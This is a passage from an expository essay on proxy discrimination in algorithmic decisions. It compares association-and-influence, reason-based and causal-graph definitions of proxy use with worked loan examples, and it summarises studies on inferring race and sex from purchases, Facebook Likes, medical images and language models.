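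The racial figures for attitudes are rough, since they come from only 228 people.

Apart from the ten products that best revealed race, none of the thousands of products and brands predicted it correctly more than about 62% of the time, and no new film did better than 54%. Some single proxies are stronger, and many are easy to guess. In 2002, whether someone read *Ebony*, a magazine aimed at Black readers, correctly predicted whether they were white 72% of the time. Owning a flashlight or a pet is a less obvious proxy. Bertrand and Kamenica suggest that pet ownership might reflect living in the suburbs.

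### How lenders sort their variables

Lenders already try to separate strong proxies from weak ones using green, yellow and red lists, which a former regulator described to Black and colleagues. Models may not use red-list variables, yellow-list variables need further analysis, and green-list variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Reviewers often first judge whether a variable is a protected characteristic and whether it seems related to creditworthiness. They then measure whether it is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", as another interviewee put it.

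In this process, lenders consider both how strongly a variable reveals a protected attribute and whether there is a good reason for it to predict repayment. Credit scores, for example, pass despite their link with race. So in practice lenders do not reject a variable just because it can reveal a protected attribute.

The lists have gaps, however. Lenders often have no data on customers' sex, national origin or disability, so they cannot measure which variables reveal them. One interviewee said that tests for disparate impact mostly covered race and sex, and that firms were "not very interested" in working out how to test for the rest because regulators seemed satisfied. The interviews included nobody from smaller lenders, whose practices may differ.

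A bigger problem is that the lists, like Sharma's test, deal with variables one at a time, so they miss variables that reveal race only in combination.

### How weak features add up

Suppose that 55% of group A and 45% of group B in the loan example have some trait. Guessing someone's group from this trait is right 55% of the time. Now suppose that the bank records many such traits, independent of one another within each group, and guesses "group A" for anyone who has more than half of them.

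| Number of traits | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 401 | 98% |

If the bank had about 7,100 traits as weak as dog ownership, each with a correlation of 0.01, it could combine them to predict the protected attribute with 80% accuracy, the same as residence alone.

Real traits are correlated. Someone who owns a gas grill is more likely to own garden furniture, so knowing both facts adds less information than knowing two independent ones. Researchers therefore have to measure how much real records reveal.

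People's purchases reveal a great deal about their race. Bertrand and Kamenica combined three standard machine learning methods to predict whether someone was white from all their answers about purchases. For people the models had not seen, the predictions were right about 79% of the time for 1992 and 87% for 2016.

Removing the strongest proxies may not help much. When the two economists dropped every item that could by itself reveal sex more than 75% of the time, the remaining items still revealed it almost perfectly. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) similarly argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a model denied the most intuitive proxies will use less intuitive ones.

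Online behaviour can also reveal protected attributes. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They reduced about 56,000 Likes to 100 numbers per person and fitted a simple statistical model to those numbers. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing African American from white users, 0.93 for men from women, and 0.88 for gay from straight men.

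Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on popular Likes that were only moderately informative, such as those for Britney Spears. Even a single random Like had some predictive value, though each additional one added less.

An AUC of 0.88 does not mean the model could reliably pick out gay men, because only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled as gay. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flagged half of the gay men would also flag about twice as many straight men.

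Medical images are a more surprising case, because radiologists widely believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from these images, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The models also worked on images from hospitals outside the training data.

The researchers could not trace the information about race to a particular part of the images. When they removed the brightest parts of chest X-rays, which show bone, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still about 0.95. In most cases, one ninth of the image could be used to predict race nearly as well as the whole image. A developer who wanted to remove information about race from these images would therefore have no obvious part to delete.

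But combining features does not always reveal much. When the same researchers tried to predict race from patients' age, sex, diseases and build instead of their images, they got an AUC of only 0.65. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55. Combining weak features works for detailed records of behaviour and for images, but not for every short list of facts.

These are mostly older results from simpler models than those in use now. A model's accuracy on new people is a lower bound on how accurately protected attributes can be predicted from the data, so a better model could only raise the figures for the same data. But people's habits may have changed since, and an association found in 2013 may have weakened.

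With language models, anything a person writes can reveal protected attributes. Sharma cites Anthis and colleagues (2025), who argue that general-purpose language models cannot satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because they can infer group membership from their inputs. Sharma also cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English in hypothetical cases, based on dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that this bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side.

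The evidence therefore supports two of the three forms of Tschantz's premise. Almost any feature probably has some detectable association with a protected attribute, and rich sets of features often reveal one, but most single features are weak proxies.

This matters for his charge of overbreadth. A definition that covered only strong single proxies would exclude most features, so it would not forbid almost all classification, but it would miss a model that could infer race from thousands of purchases. A broader definition, covering anything a model's features reveal together, would catch that model. It would also catch most models that use detailed behavioural data, regardless of what they use the data for.

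### Containing information is different from using it

Most of these studies trained a model to predict the protected attribute itself. A bank trains its model to predict default, so training leads the model to infer an applicant's race only if doing so improves those predictions.

*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* compares the two situations. A model trained to predict race from mammograms had an AUC of 0.95 and classified 87% of cases correctly. Models first trained to assess breast density and then retrained to predict race had AUCs of only 0.79 to 0.83. It made little difference whether the original density model had seen racial variation in its training, even though a model that had seen none could hardly have learned to use race in assessing density.

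In the loan example, suppose the bank also knows which brand of soap applicants buy. Suppose too that 80% of group A and 20% of group B buy one brand, and that within each group this choice is unrelated to residence or default. The bank could then infer an applicant's group from the brand as accurately as from residence.

If group membership had no effect on the risk of default, the brand would add nothing to what the bank already knew from residence. A well-trained model would give the brand no weight, even though it could reveal an applicant's group 80% of the time, just as in the original example. In that example, belonging to group A adds 0.05 to the risk, so the brand helps to predict default, and buying it raises a northern applicant's predicted risk from 0.175 to 0.197.

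## Definitions based on what the model uses

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) bases its definition on this difference between containing information and using it. A model has proxy use if some part of its computation is both strongly associated with the protected attribute A and influential on the output. This excludes revealing features that the model ignores and influential features that reveal nothing about A.

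### Looking inside the model

The Carnegie Mellon University researchers imagine several banks in a city where each postcode is mostly white or mostly Black. One bank approves applicants from the white postcodes, which is ordinary redlining. Another approves applicants from one white and one Black postcode, so its decisions have no association with race. A third approves applicants from white postcodes but hides the association between race and approval by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one and would probably turn it down.

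In the loan example, suppose that half of the applicants in each group and each part of the city are keen to borrow, and that the bank approves only keen southerners and reluctant northerners. It approves 50% of each group overall, but among keen applicants it approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B. An auditor who compared only overall approval rates would find nothing wrong, but by reading the program they would find that it tests whether an applicant lives in the south and that every decision depends on the result.

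### Association in both directions

Let P be the output of some part of the program. Datta and colleagues call P a perfect proxy for A if each determines the other, which means that there are functions f and g such that

Pr(A = f(P)) = 1 and Pr(P = g(A)) = 1

The second condition makes the definition much narrower. With enough features, a model's inputs taken together will predict almost any protected attribute, so a definition with only the first condition "would rule out most machine learnt models". The second condition also identifies which part of an input is the proxy. If only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, the proxy is that digit rather than the whole postcode.

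Perfect proxies are rare, so the researchers also give a score:

association(P, A) = 1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A)

H(A | P) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains when P is known. H(P | A) is the uncertainty about P that remains when A is known, and H(P, A) is the total uncertainty about the pair. The score is 0 if P and A are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It equals the mutual information of P and A divided by H(P, A). For residence in the loan example, this is 0.278 / 1.722, or about 0.16.

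### Influence and the two thresholds

P is influential if changing it while holding everything else fixed can change the output. To measure how influential it is, the auditor picks an applicant at random, replaces their value of P with that of another random applicant, and checks whether the decision changes:

influence(P) = Pr(the decision changes when P comes from another random applicant)

In the loan example, moving any applicant to the other half of the city reverses the decision, so residence influences every decision. The score for residence is 0.5, because half the time the other applicant lives in the same half of the city.

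A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use of A if some part of it has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. The loan model therefore has proxy use for any ε up to 0.16 and any δ up to 0.5.

Tschantz points out that when a model makes random choices, influence can mean changing the decision or changing its probability. Suppose a bank tosses a coin for each applicant, approving southerners on heads and northerners on tails. Once the coin has landed, moving the applicant to the other region changes the decision, but the chance of approval before the toss is 50% in either region. Tschantz associates the first meaning with fairness to individuals and the second with fairness to groups.

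### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

It would be convenient if an auditor could find proxy use from a model's inputs and outputs alone, without reading the program. Datta and colleagues list four properties that such a definition should have:

- **Explicit use:** if A is an influential input, the model has proxy use of A.
- **Preprocessing:** if the other inputs always determine the value of some input, calculating that value instead of supplying it does not remove proxy use.
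- **Dummy:** adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- **Independence:** if the inputs are independent of A, there is no proxy use of A.

Their theorem is that no definition of proxy use can satisfy all four. The proof, in the companion privacy paper *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), uses XOR. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and P = A XOR X₁, and take a model that computes P XOR A.

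1. A is an influential input, so the model has proxy use of A (explicit use).
2. Supplying X₁ as an extra input that the model ignores changes nothing (dummy).
3. P always equals A XOR X₁, so the model can calculate it and still have proxy use (preprocessing). The model now computes (A XOR X₁) XOR A, which is just X₁.
4. The output no longer depends on A, so A can go (dummy). What remains is a model that receives a coin toss and returns it. It should still have proxy use of A, but the coin toss is independent of A, so it cannot (independence).

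Giving up one of the properties would avoid the contradiction. Explicit use is a reasonable candidate, because the original model reads A but returns the result of a coin toss for everyone in the population. The theorem therefore shows that an exact definition based only on inputs and outputs must give up a property that seems natural, not that an exact definition is impossible.

Datta and colleagues keep versions of all four properties by defining proxy use in terms of the program's text. A program written as (A XOR X₁) XOR A has proxy use because changing A in only one of the two places it appears changes the result. A program written as X₁ does not have proxy use, even though it always gives the same output.

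The drawback is that the verdict can depend on how a programmer writes the model. Suppose that the bank which approves keen southerners and reluctant northerners records 100 postcodes of equal size, half of them in the south. One programmer writes a single test for whether a postcode is in the south, with an association of 0.16. Another writes 50 separate tests, one for each southern postcode, and never combines them. The part of the second program with the strongest association is the postcode itself, at only 0.04. If ε is 0.1, only the first program has proxy use, although both programs make the same decision about every applicant. The researchers accept that a determined programmer could evade their method, and assume that the developer cooperates with the audit.

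### Finding a proxy, judging it and removing it

Their detection algorithm calculates both scores for each part of a program that it considers, and is guaranteed to report every such part that reaches both thresholds. It could still miss many separate expressions that each have a weak influence but have a strong one together, because it may not treat them as a single part. The search can also take very long, since the number of possible parts of a linear model grows exponentially with its number of terms.

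A person then decides which of the reported uses are acceptable. The researchers call this person a "normative judgment oracle" and define proxy discrimination as proxy use that the oracle rejects. For example, they trained a credit model on Japanese data without using applicants' sex as an input. The model was a decision tree that first tested whether the applicant was jobless. This test had an association of 0.020 with sex, compared with 0.005 for the whole model. They suggested that a lender could defend the test as a business necessity. In a model that predicted school grades, short study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol, but it was also plainly relevant to grades.

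If the oracle rejects a use, a repair algorithm replaces some expression in or near the offending part with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing either the association or the influence down to its threshold. It then repeats the search until no rejected use remains.

One of the 2017 experiments shows why removing a feature may not be enough. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict high income from about 48,000 US census records, with marital status as the protected attribute. They withheld marital status, but the tree used people's relationship to the householder, which gave nearly the same information. When they removed that feature too and retrained the tree, it formed a proxy from whether a person was 31 or younger, was of a particular sex, and had capital losses of no more than $1,882.50. The proxy's association with marital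 status and its influence on the tree's predictions were both about 0.1. Removing all three features might have made the model much less accurate, so they used their repair algorithm, which left most of the tree unchanged.

The accuracy lost in a repair depends on the proxy. When the researchers planted proxies for alcohol use in models of school grades, the share of predictions that stayed the same after the repair fell roughly in line with the proxy's influence.

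The search can also find parts of a model that are more strongly associated with a protected attribute than the whole model is. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US case about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, the full promotion rule had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its separate rules for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. But the data covered only 118 people, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

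### Linear models and language models

Linear models add up weighted features, so they have no obvious intermediate steps to inspect. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore define a part of a linear model as any sum that includes some fraction of each term. If the model is Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a part is

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

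The association of a part P with A is the squared correlation between them, and its influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of Ŷ. The loan model's only term is residence, which has an association of 0.36 (0.6 squared) and an influence of 1. Because a part can include a fraction of a term, there are infinitely many parts, but the search for proxies can be solved as an optimisation problem, which took less than a second in the researchers' tests.

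The researchers tried it on two policing data sets. The first came from a model that the Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The researchers could not obtain the model, so they trained a linear one to imitate its scores for 290,085 people. This linear model contained only weak proxies for race. Parts with an association with race of at least 0.02 had an influence of up to 0.23, but for parts with an association of at least 0.04, the maximum influence was 0.04.

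In the second, they trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 features, none of which directly measured race. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white shares of the population. No single feature had an association with it above 0.73, but a combination of 58 features in the model had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

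Yeom and colleagues also let the user exempt one feature whose use is justified. A proxy is then acceptable if it would no longer be a proxy without that feature and its association with A is not much stronger than the feature's. Exempting gang membership in the Chicago model left no part with an association of 0.033 or more. In the crime model, exempting any one feature made little difference, because other features could take its place.

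The crime model also contained a part with an influence of 14.5, meaning that the part's variance was 14.5 times that of the whole model. Other terms cancelled out most of its effect. It is debatable whether a model meaningfully uses a proxy if most of the proxy's effect is cancelled out before the final score. The XOR proof raises the same problem.

The entire model also counts as one of its own parts, with an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, and an association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. At that threshold, any linear model whose scores have at least that correlation with A has proxy use, whatever the reason for the difference between groups. Yeom and colleagues see this as an advantage because the method can detect any difference in average scores. But the definition is broader than it first appears, since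 bottom-line impact alone can satisfy it.

Neither method is practical for large neural networks, which would be enormous if written out as programs of this kind. Researchers who study language models instead look for internal signals that carry information about race or sex. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that gender, race and socioeconomic status affected several models' internal representations of a user's expertise, even when the outputs showed no disparity. Changing those representations could change the outputs, including in a hiring task. Like the bank's redlining, these effects can be hidden, but no one has to hide them on purpose.

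Biased models can be repaired in some cases. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that the rates at which language models chose candidates for interview differed by up to 12% between races and genders. Neutralising the internal directions that correlated with race and gender reduced the differences to below 2.5%. But *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that biased behaviour persisted after an intervention that reversed the sign of individual neurons associated with race and ethnicity. Information about race was spread widely through the models, so finding some of the units that carry it does not guarantee a successful repair.

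### Lockers, postcodes and slight uses

Tschantz tests two-sided association on the example of a gym whose locker rooms are separated by sex. The room is a perfect proxy because a person's room and sex can each be inferred from the other. A locker number also reveals sex with certainty, but sex does not reveal the number. If each room has 100 equally used lockers, the number's association with sex is only 0.13. With 1,000 lockers in each room, the association falls to 0.09, though the number still identifies sex with certainty. On this measure, the locker number is a weaker proxy than residence in the loan example, even though the number is always right and residence is right 80% of the time.

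Datta's group replied to Tschantz that a model can produce a proxy by using the locker number to work out the locker room, but that the number itself is not the proxy. This is a good answer when the program contains that step, but it does not help with the rare marker, which only members of the group have and most of them lack. If a bank refused everyone with the marker and approved everyone else, every person it refused would be a member. Yet the marker's association with membership would be 0.03 and its influence 0.01. Sharma measures the most revealing value of a feature because one such value is enough for a model to treat part of a group differently.

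The locker room causes the opposite problem. Suppose a taxi firm predicts which exit a gym user will want to leave by from the user's locker room, because each room is near a different exit. The locker room is a perfect proxy for sex and strongly influences the prediction. The model therefore has proxy use, which only the oracle can excuse, even though the task has nothing to do with sex.

The association and influence scores cannot show whether the model uses residence partly because it indicates group membership. In the loan example, if group membership had no effect on default, predicted risk would be 0.15 in the north and 0.05 in the south. The bank would still approve everyone in the south and nobody in the north, and residence would still have an association of 0.16 and an influence of 0.5.

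Requiring some influence does not exclude many features either, since some algorithms give almost every feature a little weight. Tschantz adds that combining many models, each trained on different samples or features, gives every feature several chances to influence the result. A low δ would therefore admit almost every feature, and the definition gives no basis for a higher one. Datta and colleagues treat the thresholds as a compromise between protection and accuracy and suggest using them to decide which cases to examine first, an approach close to Tschantz's own sliding scale.

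### Reasons that fit only one group

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) examines the reasons for a single decision instead of the parts of a program. A reason is a minimal set of facts about a person such that anyone who shares them gets the same decision. A reason is a factor of proxy discrimination if it does not include A but every real person it fits has the same value of A.

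Their example is Yahya, a man rated as a good credit risk by a model trained on a simplified version of a German credit data set. The reason for his rating consists of five facts, including that he is single and is borrowing to buy a car. No single woman in the data borrowed for a car, so the reason fits only men even though it does not mention sex.

This definition can catch one-sided proxies that score poorly under the Carnegie Mellon definition, but it misses residence:

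| Feature | Two-sided association with A | Can a reason based on it alone fit only one group? |
|---|---|---|
| Residence in the loan example | 0.16 | No: 20% of northerners belong to group B |
| Locker number, 100 lockers per room | 0.13 | Yes |
| Locker room | 1 | Yes |
| Rare marker | 0.03 | Yes |

Failing to identify residence as a proxy is as serious a weakness here as it was for Sharma's test at the 95% threshold. The requirement is absolute, so one exception is enough for a reason not to count as a proxy. Yahya's reason would not have counted if the data had included one woman who was single, had a car loan and shared his other three characteristics. The result also depends on treating a pattern in the data as a fact about the world, although single women do borrow to buy cars.

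Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever the background facts allow a proxy, there are two decision rules that agree about every real person, but only one depends directly on A. They start with a rule that ignores A and create the other by reversing its decision for one person the background facts rule out, such as a single woman borrowing for a car. As in the XOR proof, whether a model uses A depends on how it would treat combinations of facts that never occur.

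They do not conclude that Yahya's treatment was unfair. They pair his reason with one for women who have the same age, savings and loan-duration categories but are not single, and the model also rates those women as good risks. To make this pairing, someone has to assume which circumstances of men correspond to which circumstances of women. Here too, a separate judgement about fairness follows the search for a proxy.

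### Whether the proxy causes the disparity

A model can use a proxy and treat groups unequally even though another feature causes the disparity. Tschantz describes an experiment to test for consequential use, in which using the proxy causes the disparity. The auditor randomly assigns many data sets to a treatment or control group, removes P from the treatment data, and then has the model score both groups. If significantly fewer treatment data sets than control data sets show a correlation between the decisions and A, the use of P causes such correlations.

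Simply deleting P may make the program fail, so the auditor has to blank it, replace it with its average or retrain the model without it. These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the loan model receives each applicant's residence and whether they buy the soap brand that 80% of group A and 20% of group B buy. At the cut-off of 0.10, the bank still approves only southerners. The table shows what happens when an auditor removes residence.

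| Treatment of residence | Risk, buyers | Risk, non-buyers | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 0.197 (north), 0.075 (south) | 0.175 (north), 0.053 (south) | 20% | 80% |
| Blank, which the program reads as "south" | 0.075 | 0.053 | 100% | 100% |
| Replaced by the average | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0% | 0% |
| Left out and the model retrained | 0.158 | 0.092 | 20% | 80% |

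Blanking or averaging residence closes the gap, so an auditor who did either would conclude that the use of residence caused the gap. But retraining without residence leaves the gap unchanged, because the algorithm then relies more on soap and the bank approves non-buyers instead of southerners. The same thing happened in the census experiment, where the new tree built another proxy for marital status.

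Even the two methods that leave the model unchanged can disagree. With a cut-off of 0.12, the original model would make the same decisions. Blanking residence would still close the gap, but averaging it would not, because only non-buyers would now qualify.

Tschantz also considers replacing causation with intention, which would require that someone used the proxy in order to produce a disparity. The two requirements differ because a person can intend a disparity and fail to produce one, or produce one by accident.

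The right method for testing consequential use depends on the decision the auditor has to make. A regulator considering a ban on residence as a feature should look at a model retrained without it, because banks would retrain theirs after a ban. An auditor asking whether the existing model's use of residence led it to refuse a particular applicant should keep the model as it is and change the applicant's residence.

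## Definitions based on causal paths

An auditor who changes an applicant's residence in a model's input learns how the model responds to residence, but not how residence became linked with group membership or the model's other features. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) includes those links in its definition of proxy discrimination by starting from a causal graph.

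A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, and the variables it reaches are descendants of the one where it starts. No directed path leads back to its start. In the loan example, group membership has an arrow to residence, because the city's history has separated the groups, and both variables have arrows to default. The bank's model adds an arrow from residence to the prediction.

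A structural equation is a rule for calculating a variable from its direct causes and random noise, which stands for every influence outside the graph. The equation works in only one direction, so moving an applicant north raises their risk of default, but raising their risk would not change where they live. To work out the effect of do(P = p), an analyst deletes the arrows into P, replaces P's equation with the constant p and recalculates P's descendants.

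### Two starting points

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a descendant of A that someone chooses to label as a proxy. They have in mind a clearly defined, observable quantity that correlates with A but should not affect the prediction. They prefer intervening on the proxy to intervening on A because an experimenter can easily change the name on an application, whereas nobody can assign race at random and it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean.

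A prediction exhibits potential proxy discrimination if some directed path from A to the prediction passes through a proxy. It exhibits proxy discrimination if setting the proxy changes the distribution of predictions. A model is free of it if, for every pair of values p and p′,

Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

If someone labels residence a proxy, the loan model fails this test, since it predicts 0.19 for everyone in the north and 0.06 for everyone in the south. Residence is its only input, so it would have to give every applicant the same prediction to pass.

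The second approach starts by choosing resolving variables, which are variables that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The usual example is the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women, according to Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people, and within departments there was a slight bias in their favour. Treating the choice of department as a resolving variable means accepting the path from sex through department to admission. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path leads to it from A without passing through any resolving variable.

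Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical viewpoint, because it forbids every path from A except the approved ones. Their benevolent viewpoint allows every path except those through named proxies. The two viewpoints therefore differ most in how they treat features that nobody has labelled.

The sceptical viewpoint comes close to the overbreadth in Tschantz's dilemma. Race and sex are usually settled before a person has a school, a job, an income or a shopping history, so almost any recorded fact about an adult could be a descendant of one or the other. The rule forbids the model to use any such fact until someone approves it. A regulator can avoid this by approving more features, but then the list of approvals mostly determines which features the model may use.

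The benevolent viewpoint comes close to being too narrow. In the earlier example, the bank also knows which brand of soap applicants buy. If it names residence as a proxy and retrains the model without it, the model relies on soap instead and the gap in approvals remains. The new model is free of proxy discrimination under this definition, because residence has no effect on the choice of soap and nobody has labelled soap a proxy. The definition can therefore miss proxies nobody thought to name, and machine learning's ability to find such proxies is a large part of why people worry about proxy discrimination.

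### Removing a proxy's influence

The benevolent viewpoint comes with a removal procedure, which is easiest to follow in a linear model. Suppose that the differences in risk in the loan example arise partly through applicants' debts, X, in thousands of dollars. Let A be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and let P be 1 for the north and 0 for the south:

X = 5 + 5A + 6P + N

True risk = 0.04P + 0.01X

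The noise N is 2 for a random half of the applicants and −2 for the rest. The average risks are unchanged, for example 0.20 for members of group A in the north. The bank fits a model of the form Ŷ = bP + cX. Without any constraint, the fit gives the true values, b = 0.04 and c = 0.01. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Set P to a fixed value p, which deletes the arrow from A to P.
2. Substitute the equation for debts into the model: Ŷ = (b + 6c)p + c(5 + 5A + N).
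3. Require that the result not depend on p. This constrains the coefficient on residence: b = −6c.
4. Choose c to fit the training data. The model is now Ŷ = c(X − 6P).

The quantity X − 6P equals 5 + 5A + N. It includes each applicant's personal variation in debt (N) and the effect of group membership on debt that does not pass through residence (5A).

Withholding residence would not have been enough, because living in the north also raises debts, which the model uses. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that withholding a proxy works if no directed path leads from the proxy to a feature. Otherwise the proxy must be an input so that the model can subtract its effect. The table compares three versions of the model, each fitted by least squares, with the usual cut-off of 0.10.

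| Model | Change in Ŷ if everyone moved from south to north | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: 0.04P + 0.01X | +0.10 | 10% | 80% |
| Residence withheld: 0.0122X | +0.07 | 10% | 80% |
| Corrected: 0.0168(X − 6P) | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The corrected model passes the test but refuses everyone in group A. Fitting raised c from 0.01 to 0.0168 because the adjusted debts reveal group membership, which helps predict who lives in the riskier north. Other numbers would give a less extreme result, but the definition permits this one because it removes only the proxy's influence and leaves any influence A has through other paths. If someone also labelled debts a proxy, the model would have nothing left to use.

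The correction also gives northern applicants scores about 0.10 lower than those of southern applicants with the same debts. Kilbertus and colleagues define an individual version of proxy discrimination, which compares predictions for different values of P among people with the same X. The corrected model fails this test, while the model that uses only debts passes it. Each model therefore passes under one version of the definition and fails under the other, which supports Tschantz's complaint that each relation has several exact forms and no canonical one.

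The figure of 6 has to be the causal effect of residence on debt, not the difference the bank observes. Northerners owe 15 on average and southerners 6. This difference is 9 rather than 6 because the north also has more members of group A. If the bank subtracted 9P, moving north would lower an applicant's score. The observed difference equals the causal effect only if A does not influence both residence and debts. Kilbertus and colleagues call estimating such effects a hard problem.

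Removal is harder from the sceptical viewpoint. Suppose the bank accepts residence as a resolving variable and wants to remove the remaining path from group membership through debts. A model that does not receive A has no general way to subtract this influence. The bank can drop debts, but that also discards the part of debt that comes from residence, which the bank had accepted. If the model did receive A, the bank could subtract 5c from the score of every member of group A, but blindness, the usual safeguard against disparate treatment, forbids giving A to the model.

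### What observed data cannot settle

Both viewpoints require a causal graph, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data cannot always take its place. Their proof uses two imagined worlds, which they take from Hardt, Price and Srebro and reinterpret as causal graphs. Both have the same protected attribute, outcome and pair of features:

- In the first, A influences X₁, and X₁ determines the chance of Y. The second feature is X₂ = X₁ − A.
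- In the second, A influences Y, and X₂ is Y plus random noise. The first feature is X₁ = A + X₂.

With suitable probabilities, the two worlds produce exactly the same data, and the best prediction of Y is the same for every person. Suppose X₁ is a resolving variable. In the first world, A affects the best prediction only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the second, the best prediction depends on A and X₂, whose sum happens to equal X₁, so there is unresolved discrimination because A affects the prediction without going through X₁.

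Any test that uses only the protected attribute, the features, the outcomes and the predictions must give the same result in both worlds. Such tests include correlation, mutual information, and comparisons of approval or error rates.

The theorem shows only that such tests sometimes fail to settle the question. The two worlds match only because their probabilities balance exactly, and researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume that no such balance occurs, an assumption called faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that designing a predictor can easily create such a balance. In the corrected loan model, for example, the bank chose the coefficients so that the two paths from residence to the prediction would cancel.

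### Effects that cancel

Tschantz gives a minimal example of cancellation. Let Ŷ = P + X₁, where P causes X₁ to equal −P in the population. Changing P in the model's input while holding X₁ fixed changes the output, so P has influence in Datta and colleagues' sense. But setting P in the world also changes X₁ and leaves the prediction at zero, so there is no proxy discrimination under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition. Conversely, if Ŷ = X₁ and P causes X₁ to equal P, setting P in the world changes the prediction, but changing only the model's input P does not.

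Cancellation seems harmless when it leaves every prediction unchanged, but effects can also cancel only on average, while individual predictions still change. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college that admits students based on their hobbies, which match gender perfectly. One department admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and the other does the opposite. The overall admission rate is 32% for both sexes because most men and most women apply to the department that usually rejects applicants of their sex. If everyone were assigned the same hobby, the overall rate would be the same whichever hobby it was, so the college passes the test for proxy discrimination.

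Their remedy is to set other variables at the same time. An algorithm is interventionally fair if, for every set K of other variables and every value k,

Pr(Ŷ | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

Holding the department fixed reveals the college's discrimination, since the two rates become 80% and 20%. Salimi and colleagues consider this standard too strict for practice, so they let the user name admissible variables, much like resolving variables, and require equality only when K includes all of them. An algorithm meets this weaker standard, called justifiable fairness, if every directed path from A to the decision passes through an admissible variable. The fix for cancellation therefore relies on a list of approved variables, much as the sceptical viewpoint does.

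### Proxies that do not descend from A

A feature can also predict an attribute without being its effect. Tschantz's example, taken from Walmart, is an employer that wants workers with low healthcare costs and favours people who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the low costs and the willingness, and neither causes the other. Willingness to gather carts is therefore not a descendant of low healthcare costs and cannot be a proxy for them under this definition.

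In that case the auditor could treat health itself as the protected attribute. Race is more difficult because a person's surname and the race they report both come largely from their parents, so a graph might show ancestry as a cause of each. A surname would then not count as a proxy for race, although lenders use surnames to estimate it. The sickle-cell allele would be excluded for the same reason, so the definition would give a sensible answer about the genetic test but a bad one about surnames. If ancestry were the protected attribute instead, the surname and the allele would both be its descendants, and only the choice of labels could distinguish them. Some critics also argue that names and neighbourhoods partly constitute race, in which case an arrow from race to either would be a mistake.

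### When the graph is wrong or disputed

Omitting an arrow from a causal graph can hide discrimination. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated credit decisions that discriminated directly against women. They measured the share of decisions that would change if an applicant's gender changed along forbidden paths only. With the correct graph, the share was 43%. When they left out the arrow from gender to the outcome, it fell to 1.2%, the same as in a simulation without discrimination. Adding an arrow that did not belong had little effect, giving 44.5%. A lender could therefore pass its own audit by leaving out the wrong arrow, whether by mistake or on purpose. Their separate simulation of proxy discrimination is less informative because it penalises applicants over 55 but generates age independently of gender, so age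 is not a proxy for gender in any ordinary sense.

Reporting a margin of error does not solve this problem. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled a simulated dataset, inferred graphs from each sample and measured how much the results varied. When they ruled out only arrows into A, changing A from 0 to 1 turned 58% of one classifier's negative predictions positive (interval 50% to 67%). When they instead ruled out an arrow from A to one of the two features, the figure was 0.4% (interval 0% to 7%). The intervals cover variation across the graphs that the assumptions allow, but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

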